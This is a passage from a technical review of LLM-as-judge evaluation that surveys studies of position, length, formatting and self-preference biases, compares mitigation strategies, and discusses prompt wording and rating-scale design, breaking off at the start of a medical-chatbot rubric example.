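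Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, so it would help to know beforehand which verdicts will flip when the order is reversed. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on four judges' internal activations, recorded while each judge graded a pair in one order. For all four, it predicted flips on new pairs better than a baseline that didn't use the activations. The method requires access to the judge's internals.

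Another approach is to let the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their prompt, consistency fell in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge reversed its preference or answered "Equal" in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first, so adding the option changed how it chose between the two summaries.

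The option worked better when combined with what Zarei and colleagues call reflection. The judge first analysed each summary separately on four criteria (factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency), without naming a winner. It then used both analyses to compare the summaries on each criterion. The combination cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either addition. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, inconsistency fell from 82% to 36%.

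That baseline was weak, however, because judging by criterion without reflection had made most judges less consistent than the plain prompt. Against the plain forced choice in the table above, the combination still did better in seven of eight settings, but GPT-4o-mini with the article first got worse, from 28% to 36%. Much of the consistency also came from judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did on 51% to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%, which may be too few for an evaluator who needs a ranking. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so nobody knows whether the summaries judged equal really were equally good.

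### Length

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be biased, or the longer answers may contain more of what the user needed. A padding test separates these explanations by adding words to an answer without adding information. It needs a companion test in which the shorter answer leaves something out, because a judge that ignores missing content would still do well on the padding test.

For the padding test, Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. For the companion test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The bias scores below are the share of verdicts favoring the longer (or formatted) version minus the share favoring the other. They run from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

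| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (padding test) | Picks the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges recognised real completeness, but three also rewarded padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer, though on 50 pairs its score of −0.12 is a difference of only six verdicts and may be chance. In 16 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was longer.

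Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias had become very small. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011 on MT-Bench. They warn that they tried only one prompt. They also used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in many ways besides length, and a judge that favours length on some questions and brevity on others will show a correlation near zero. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also used ordinary answers and found a mild preference for length, with the longer answer winning 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. A padding test is more sensitive to this bias because only length differs, but it is less informative about how often the bias decides a real comparison.

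The effect was much stronger for summaries. When Zarei and colleagues' judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the time. The researchers then had the models revise their summaries until their word counts were within 10% of a target, set at a tenth of the article's length. After revision, the longer summary won 57% of the time, although winners and losers differed by only about one word on average. Bias does not explain all of the original 74%, because one of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, had typically written less than a quarter of the words requested, so its drafts must have left out a good deal that the others included.

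Where human labels exist, an evaluator can measure length bias without padding any answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 0.20. The study also found that judges favour informative answers even when they are wrong. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and judges were more than 65% accurate. When that share rose to 50%, their accuracy fell to just above chance. A benchmark in which detail and correctness usually go together can therefore hide this bias.

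The most reliable countermeasure is to compare outputs of similar length. Zarei and colleagues did this by rewriting the outputs, so the judge no longer grades what the systems first produced. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a less intrusive method, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of about the same length. Changing the judge's prompt did not help reliably. None of the strategies that Soumik examined in detail reduced length bias in every judge. The one that most improved agreement with people moved four of the five judges further towards the longer answer, with GPT-4o's length bias going from −0.04 to +0.28.

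### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. Judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type. Each version came first half the time. Style bias ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean it picked the formatted version 88% of the time.

Position bias, by contrast, was at most 0.04 in all five judges, and Soumik concludes that it has become negligible. The test can't support that conclusion because it used two identical answers, which any competent judge can see are tied. Soumik's other results show that order did matter when the answers differed. On MT-Bench, recording a tie after a flip raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. Soumik calls this position sensitivity and distinguishes it from position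 bias, but the evaluator has to deal with it either way.

A preference for formatting is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two people is a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap for the Gemini models is too large for this to explain. For mathematics, where lists and headings may help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time, but for creative writing their scores were only 0.25 and 0.

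The pairs in a style test should look like the outputs that the judge will grade. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured style bias by putting a single bullet mark in front of an answer, and found that the result depended on the answer's length. The test also kept the two versions in a fixed order, so an apparent preference for bullets could have been a preference for one position.

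With enough human ratings, an evaluator can estimate the effect of formatting from ordinary outputs. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model to the difference between a judge's ratings and people's, with a separate term for bold or italic type, headers and lists. To check the method, the researchers made a judge penalize one feature at a time, and the statistical model recovered the direction and size of the bias they had introduced.

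Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it, but tested neither. Removing it is reasonable when only the content counts, but a mistake when users will read the formatted text, because a well-placed table or list then makes the answer better. Of the strategies Soumik tested, asking the judge to reason step by step helped most. It lowered style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, which still leaves a strong preference.

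### Nine strategies compared

The main purpose of Soumik's study was to compare countermeasures. It covers nine strategies, one of which is the plain prompt that serves as the baseline. The other eight are:

- swapping the order and recording a tie when the verdicts differ;
- asking the same model three times at different temperatures and taking the majority;
- a panel of models from different companies;
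- a rubric with five criteria;
- step-by-step reasoning;
- a reference answer;
- "Combined Budget", described below;
- a fuller and more expensive combination.

Soumik ran them on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, 200 LLMBar pairs and 375 pairs made to test for biases, including length and formatting bias. The experiments date from April to June 2025, so all five judges are old by current standards.

Combined Budget puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, explains its reasoning step by step, and then gives a verdict. The verdict is a separate field, so it may not match the scores. The evaluator makes two calls per comparison, swapping the answers for the second, and records a tie if the verdicts differ. A thousand comparisons cost about $1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $15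 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the correct label, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
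| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, Soumik tested four strategies on each of the five judges, making 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. About one of these would be expected to look significant by chance. Three gains remained significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for this: Combined Budget with Claude (11.5 points), Combined Budget with Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5) and step-by-step reasoning with Claude (7.3). The third is less certain because it remained significant in Soumik's regression analysis but not in the simpler McNemar's test. The rubric alone produced no significant gain on MT-Bench, and on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

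The best result, 71.0%, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Combined Budget probably did well partly because MT-Bench includes ties. With the plain prompt, Flash judged only 4% of comparisons to be ties, compared with 24% in the human labels, so it necessarily missed most of them. Combined Budget raised Flash's share to 16%. On LLMBar, which has no ties, the same strategy lowered Llama's score by 13 points, GPT-4o's by 8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7. Step-by-step reasoning didn't lower any judge's score on either benchmark, so it is the safer choice for an evaluator who hasn't tested the alternatives.

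### Judges of images and text

Judges that grade answers about images show the same biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five such judges by swapping the order of answers and by giving them wordier versions with the same meaning. The judges varied widely in how much order affected them, and wordiness affected them even more.

The main part of the benchmark tests whether judges use the image. Lee and colleagues had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black rectangle and had them score the answers again. A judge can't check an answer without the image, so its score should fall. On a scale where 1 means every score dropped to the minimum and 0 means none dropped, the average was 0.29. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.91, but GPT-5.1 reached only 0.19. Its result was still only 0.20 when the question was blank too, so GPT-5.1 kept giving good marks to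 answers it couldn't check.

### Stronger judges and new models

Stronger judges are generally less sensitive to order. In Norman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest flip rates on both benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a far smaller net preference than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.002 versus 0.125). But GPT-5.4 flipped on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs, more than twice as often as the small open-weight GPT-OSS-120b. A low flip rate on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a low rate on closer comparisons. Opus 4.6 flipped on 47% of the pairs in the tampered experiments. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in only one order on 30% of those pairs, a lower rate partly because it was more often wrong in both orders.

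There is little sign that stronger judges are less prone to the other biases. Of Soumik's five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown and nearly the strongest for padding. Among the judges of images, the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic scored slightly worse overall than the 7-billion-parameter version. Soumik's style test hasn't been repeated here on models from late 2026, so its figures are a reason to test a current judge for bias, but they don't estimate how biased that judge is.

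Countermeasures transfer poorly between models. On MT-Bench, Combined Budget gained 11.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but lost half a point with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Zarei and colleagues' study, putting the article first nearly halved GPT-5-mini's flip rate but raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 33% to 53%. Lee and colleagues prompted three judges to check the question, the image and the answer before scoring. The overall reliability score rose from 0.61 to 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-VL, but fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for LLaVA-Critic. An evaluator who changes judges should rerun the bias tests with and without the countermeasure, using pairs as close in quality as those the new judge will have to compare.

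## Measuring whether judges favour their own or related models' outputs

A judge that ranks its own outputs first may be biased, or its outputs may be the best. Self-preference means rating one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of that quality.

### Separating bias from merit

Suppose a judge compares its own output with another model's on 100 tasks and picks its own 65 times. According to human labels, its own output really was better on 60 of them. The judge gave itself five wins too many, but this net figure can hide very different behaviour:

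| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own output when it is better (60 tasks) | 60 | 45 |
| Picks its own output when it is worse (40 tasks) | 5 | 20 |
| Total wins for its own output | 65 | 65 |
| Correct verdicts | 95 | 65 |

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the net figure into wins that the judge wrongly gives itself and wins that it wrongly gives away:

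net bias = (share of tasks where its own output is worse × rate of picking it there) − (share where its own output is better × rate of rejecting it there)

For Judge B this is 0.40 × 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.05. Judge A reaches the same 0.05 with far fewer mistakes.

Even Judge B picking its own worse output 50% of the time doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that can't tell which output is better will often pick the worse one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's output with an equally inferior one from another model and repeat the comparison. If Judge B picks the substitute 45% of the time, only 5 of the 50 percentage points can be due to Judge B having written the output.

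### Tasks with known answers

Mathematics, factual questions and code allow a clean test of self-preference because a program can check which answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it picked its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that got the answer wrong.

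Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment and three others with their substitute answers, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, based on only 20 problems. Their method can also remove too much, because if the substitute comes from a model related to the judge, the subtraction also cancels any preference for related models.

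Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether objective criteria eliminate self-preference. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On unit tests for code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it was right on 97% of these tests and rarely passed other models' faulty code. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than when judges checked criteria or gave scores.

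### The same output before several judges

Where no answer key exists, an evaluator can keep the output fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. The main measure is

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

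A positive number means the judge placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 positions, and 1.26 when judges received no grading criteria.

| Judge | Rank bias | Competitors it ranked below its own answer | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
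| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Win rates alone are misleading because they ignore how other judges rank the same answers. They would make Claude Opus 5 look the most biased and the Qwen models only modestly biased, but the other judges also placed Opus 5 near the top, at about 2.0 on average. Its rank bias could therefore hardly exceed one position, so its value of 0.97 doesn't show that it is fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Raw scores also mislead because judges use the scale differently. Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all competitors.

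Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with doctors' opinions, so any one judge might be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong. But the judges can't all be right about their own answers, because the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5 and, going by the win rates in the table, the judges ranked their own answers at 3.4 on average.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes a similar approach to general tasks. It uses three outside models' verdicts as the standard of quality, so any errors those models share will distort the measured bias.

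### Pairs of equal quality

A judge has no legitimate reason to keep choosing its own output over an equally good one. Yang, Hu and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026). Twenty models answered 100 general questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

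Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it picked its own both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, picking its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine favoured other models'.

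Seven of the 20 judges failed a basic competence check, picking the clearly better of two answers less than 80% of the time, so their scores mean little. For the rest, the result depends on two models' judgements of whether answers are equal in quality. Three human experts agreed with these equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. The baseline can't completely cancel general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers will still seem to favour itself, because the baseline contains only other models' answers.

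### Recognition, familiarity and stated authorship

One early explanation was that judges recognise their own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better models were at recognising their own news summaries, the more they preferred them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments, substituting other models' summaries for the judge's own as a comparison, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

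Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in the same year that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four open-weight model families and never having a judge grade its own outputs. A judge assigned text from its own family about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) that it assigned to other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference for the family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since judges may also find good answers easier to predict.

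A judge may also react to being told who the author is. To isolate this effect, an August 2026 experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used no prose written by the judges. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

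Chae and colleagues found that seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores when the selections were unlabelled. The gap fell to 0.003 points after they adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost only two adjacent scores. They then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made no significant difference. Relative to their unlabelled scores, six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

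A smaller effect also appeared on full research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The lack of self-preference without labels is harder to generalise, because selections of prewritten sentences contain none of the judge's own phrasing for it to recognise or find familiar.

### Relatives, students and similar models

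A judge may favour models that share its developer, training data or mistakes. Awuni and colleagues found that when a judge picks its own family more often than other families, the gap mostly reflects that family's quality. The gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the family's overall strength, and it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased. To measure bias, the researchers instead compared the support a family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other judges. Yi's outputs received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a preference of 7.6 points. The preference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for human labels on a subset of the comparisons didn't reduce the effect.

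These judges were unreliable, with a flip rate of 55.4%. Each flip counted as a tie, which probably makes the measured preference too small. Judges also differ in whether they favour their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points less favourable to its own family than the other judges were.

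*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines judges that grade models trained on the judges' own outputs. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models, or teachers, then judged these students against one another. For a pair of students, the leakage score measures how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and the excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average.

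For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so leakage isn't inevitable. It was weaker when the judge was only a relative of the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
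| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up a recognisable style, which judges can favour without identifying its source. Evaluators often can't rule out this bias, because most developers don't disclose what their models were trained on.

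Models can also be similar without any known connection. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies. Their measure is like Cohen's kappa but uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. It counts models that make the same mistake as more similar than models that make different ones. Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice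 version (51% to 41%).

A judge can favour outputs from its own or related models even if it has no preference for their style or author. If it treats a wrong answer as correct, it will pass that answer whoever wrote it, and similar models are more likely to give that answer. A reference answer should help, since the judge no longer has to rely on its own view of what is correct.

### What the usual remedies leave uncorrected

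Hiding which model wrote an answer removes the effect of labels, but most self-preference remains. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the average rank bias on 200 questions was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The slightly lower bias with names shown may not conflict with Chae and colleagues' result, because a judge shown a list of model names may not know which is its own. Names also carry reputations. In a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

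Rewriting outputs to disguise their style has had mixed results. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, removing stylistic features cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In another, which used human labels, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards its students.

Barring a model from grading itself removes direct self-preference, but still allows related models and models trained on its outputs to judge it. Barring its whole family also excludes the related models, but not models from other developers that are similar to it or were trained on its outputs. Either rule can also be unfair if candidates are graded by different judges. Suppose three equally good models grade one another, and model A scores everything one point too high. The other two each receive one of A's inflated scores and A receives none, so A's average is half a point lower than theirs. The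 evaluator can avoid this by using only judges from families with no candidate in the test. In pairwise grading, the evaluator only needs to exclude judges related to either candidate in the pair.

If a judge from the same model family has graded the outputs, the evaluator can regrade them with a judge from another family. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) did this for four GPT-based systems and one Claude-based system, and the GPT and Claude judges ranked all five in the same order. *User as Code* (2026) also found identical rankings when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a Gemini judge, but every system in that test used Gemini to write its answers, so a preference for Gemini would have helped them all. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT and Gemini judges and found no consistent advantage for models from the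 judge's own family. As a precaution, it kept the lower of the two judges' scores for each item.

Averaging scores from judges of different model families reduces self-preference. If one judge in five gives its own model 10 extra points, that model's average rises by two points. When every candidate has its own judge on the panel, these gains roughly cancel, but a candidate without one is at a disadvantage. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but didn't eliminate it. The improvement came mostly from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families. Averaging also can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which judges of clinical answers favoured those written by models over those written by humans, largely because of their length and style.

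Changing the prompt reduces self-preference in some judges. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice as the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less for the other three. Asking judges to reason is less dependable. It reduced harmful self-preference in Chen and colleagues' tests, but when Roytburg and colleagues used substitute answers as a control, reasoning made the Qwen models' self-preference worse.

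Li and colleagues compared several corrections for this bias on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points without correction and 15.6 with reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, the smallest gap of any method they tried.

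## Writing the question, the scale and the rubric

When tests reveal a fault in a judge, the evaluator can replace the judge or rewrite its instructions. Rewriting is easier, but almost every choice in the instructions affects the verdicts.

### Scores or comparisons

*SCAN* (2025), a paper on assessing models' capabilities, reports that earlier studies generally found pairwise grading more reliable than pointwise grading. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that pairwise verdicts are easier to sway. The researchers took pairs of MT-Bench answers and made the one a judge had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering. In pairwise grading, the judge then switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, its preference changed only 9% of the time.

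Some of those rewritten answers may really have been better, since the model that rewrote them was newer than the models that wrote the originals. In a second test, which avoids this problem, judges assessed only whether two replies followed formatting instructions, and a program had already confirmed that both did. The four judges, all open-weight models, gave the two replies the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In pairwise grading, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

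Scoring outputs separately can hide real differences as well as irrelevant ones. Ebadian and colleagues' judges all became less accurate when they scored the tampered experiment designs separately. Pairwise grading is therefore better when the evaluator needs to detect small differences and has controlled for style. Pointwise grading is better for deciding whether an output is good enough to use, or when developers may have tuned their systems to the judge's preferences.

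### How far verdicts move when only the wording changes

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the evaluator asks the same question in different words. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated identical prompts, to separate the effect of wording from random error:

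loss from rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between the two wordings

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better reply | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 |

These averages leave out judges whose verdicts matched on fewer than 90% of repeated, identical prompts, because that much random error hides the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

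Judges differed widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2, though most ratings that changed did so by a single point. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. The study included no OpenAI models.

Some of the loss may come from real differences in meaning between the paired instructions. A program checked that both instructions in a pair asked for the same labels in the same direction, but nobody independently rated whether they meant the same thing. In an earlier, withdrawn version of the benchmark, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge.

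The software that runs a judge can also affect how consistent its verdicts are. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through a direct connection, its verdicts on identical prompts matched 99.8% of the time, but they matched only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. An evaluator should therefore test the judge in the software that will run it.

Even a typo can change how a judge scores. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an output from the effect of the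 prompt:

P(score is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the output's quality, which is the same for all four versions of the prompt. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring at least k, and α measures how sharply scores rise with quality. Both βₖ and α can differ between versions. If θ is 1, α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5, the output has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

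From the fitted model, Choi and colleagues calculate two measures:

- Prompt consistency. For each version of the prompt, they measure how much quality varies among outputs that received the same score. They then take the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions and divide it by the mean. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.10.
- Marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.70.

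No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-4o-mini when rating the fluency of summaries (0.06 against 0.60), but less consistent when rating their coherence (0.29 against 0.06). Judges of images did worst, with values from 0.16 to 1.32. An evaluator can't convert these values into a number of changed verdicts, so the JudgeSense measure is easier to act on.

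### How many points the scale should have

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. The judges still chose among five scores, so this doesn't test how they would answer a yes-or-no question. But if the evaluator only needs to know whether an output passes, small movements between scores just add noise.

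A scale can also have too few points. Choi and colleagues had judges rate the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of dialogue on scales of three, five and seven points. Marginal reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points and from 0.90 to 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. Longer scales should improve reliability somewhat, because a finer score carries more information about an output's quality. They did not consistently make judges less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

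Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six judges scored the same 150 items on all three. The judges' average score agreed best with the students' average on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Everyone could use fractions, so the experiment tested the scale's range rather than the number of points available. The best scale also varied between the six benchmarks, with only 25 items from each. On open-ended tasks, a judge's scores on different scales often differed even after conversion to a common range, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that 7 out of 10 is equivalent to 3.5 out of 5.

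Jang, Choi and Lee (2026) found that, in both Korean and English, judges were more reliable when a higher number on the scale meant better quality. Scales with numbers or detailed descriptions also gave more consistent verdicts than scales made of words alone. A reasonable default is a yes-or-no answer for a decision and, for a question of degree, a five-point scale with a description of each point and 5 as the best.

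### Turning one rating into several criteria

Suppose an adult with a fever asks a medical chatbot how to take paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States), and it replies:

> Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours until the fever goes. Drink plenty of water, and see a doctor if you get worse.

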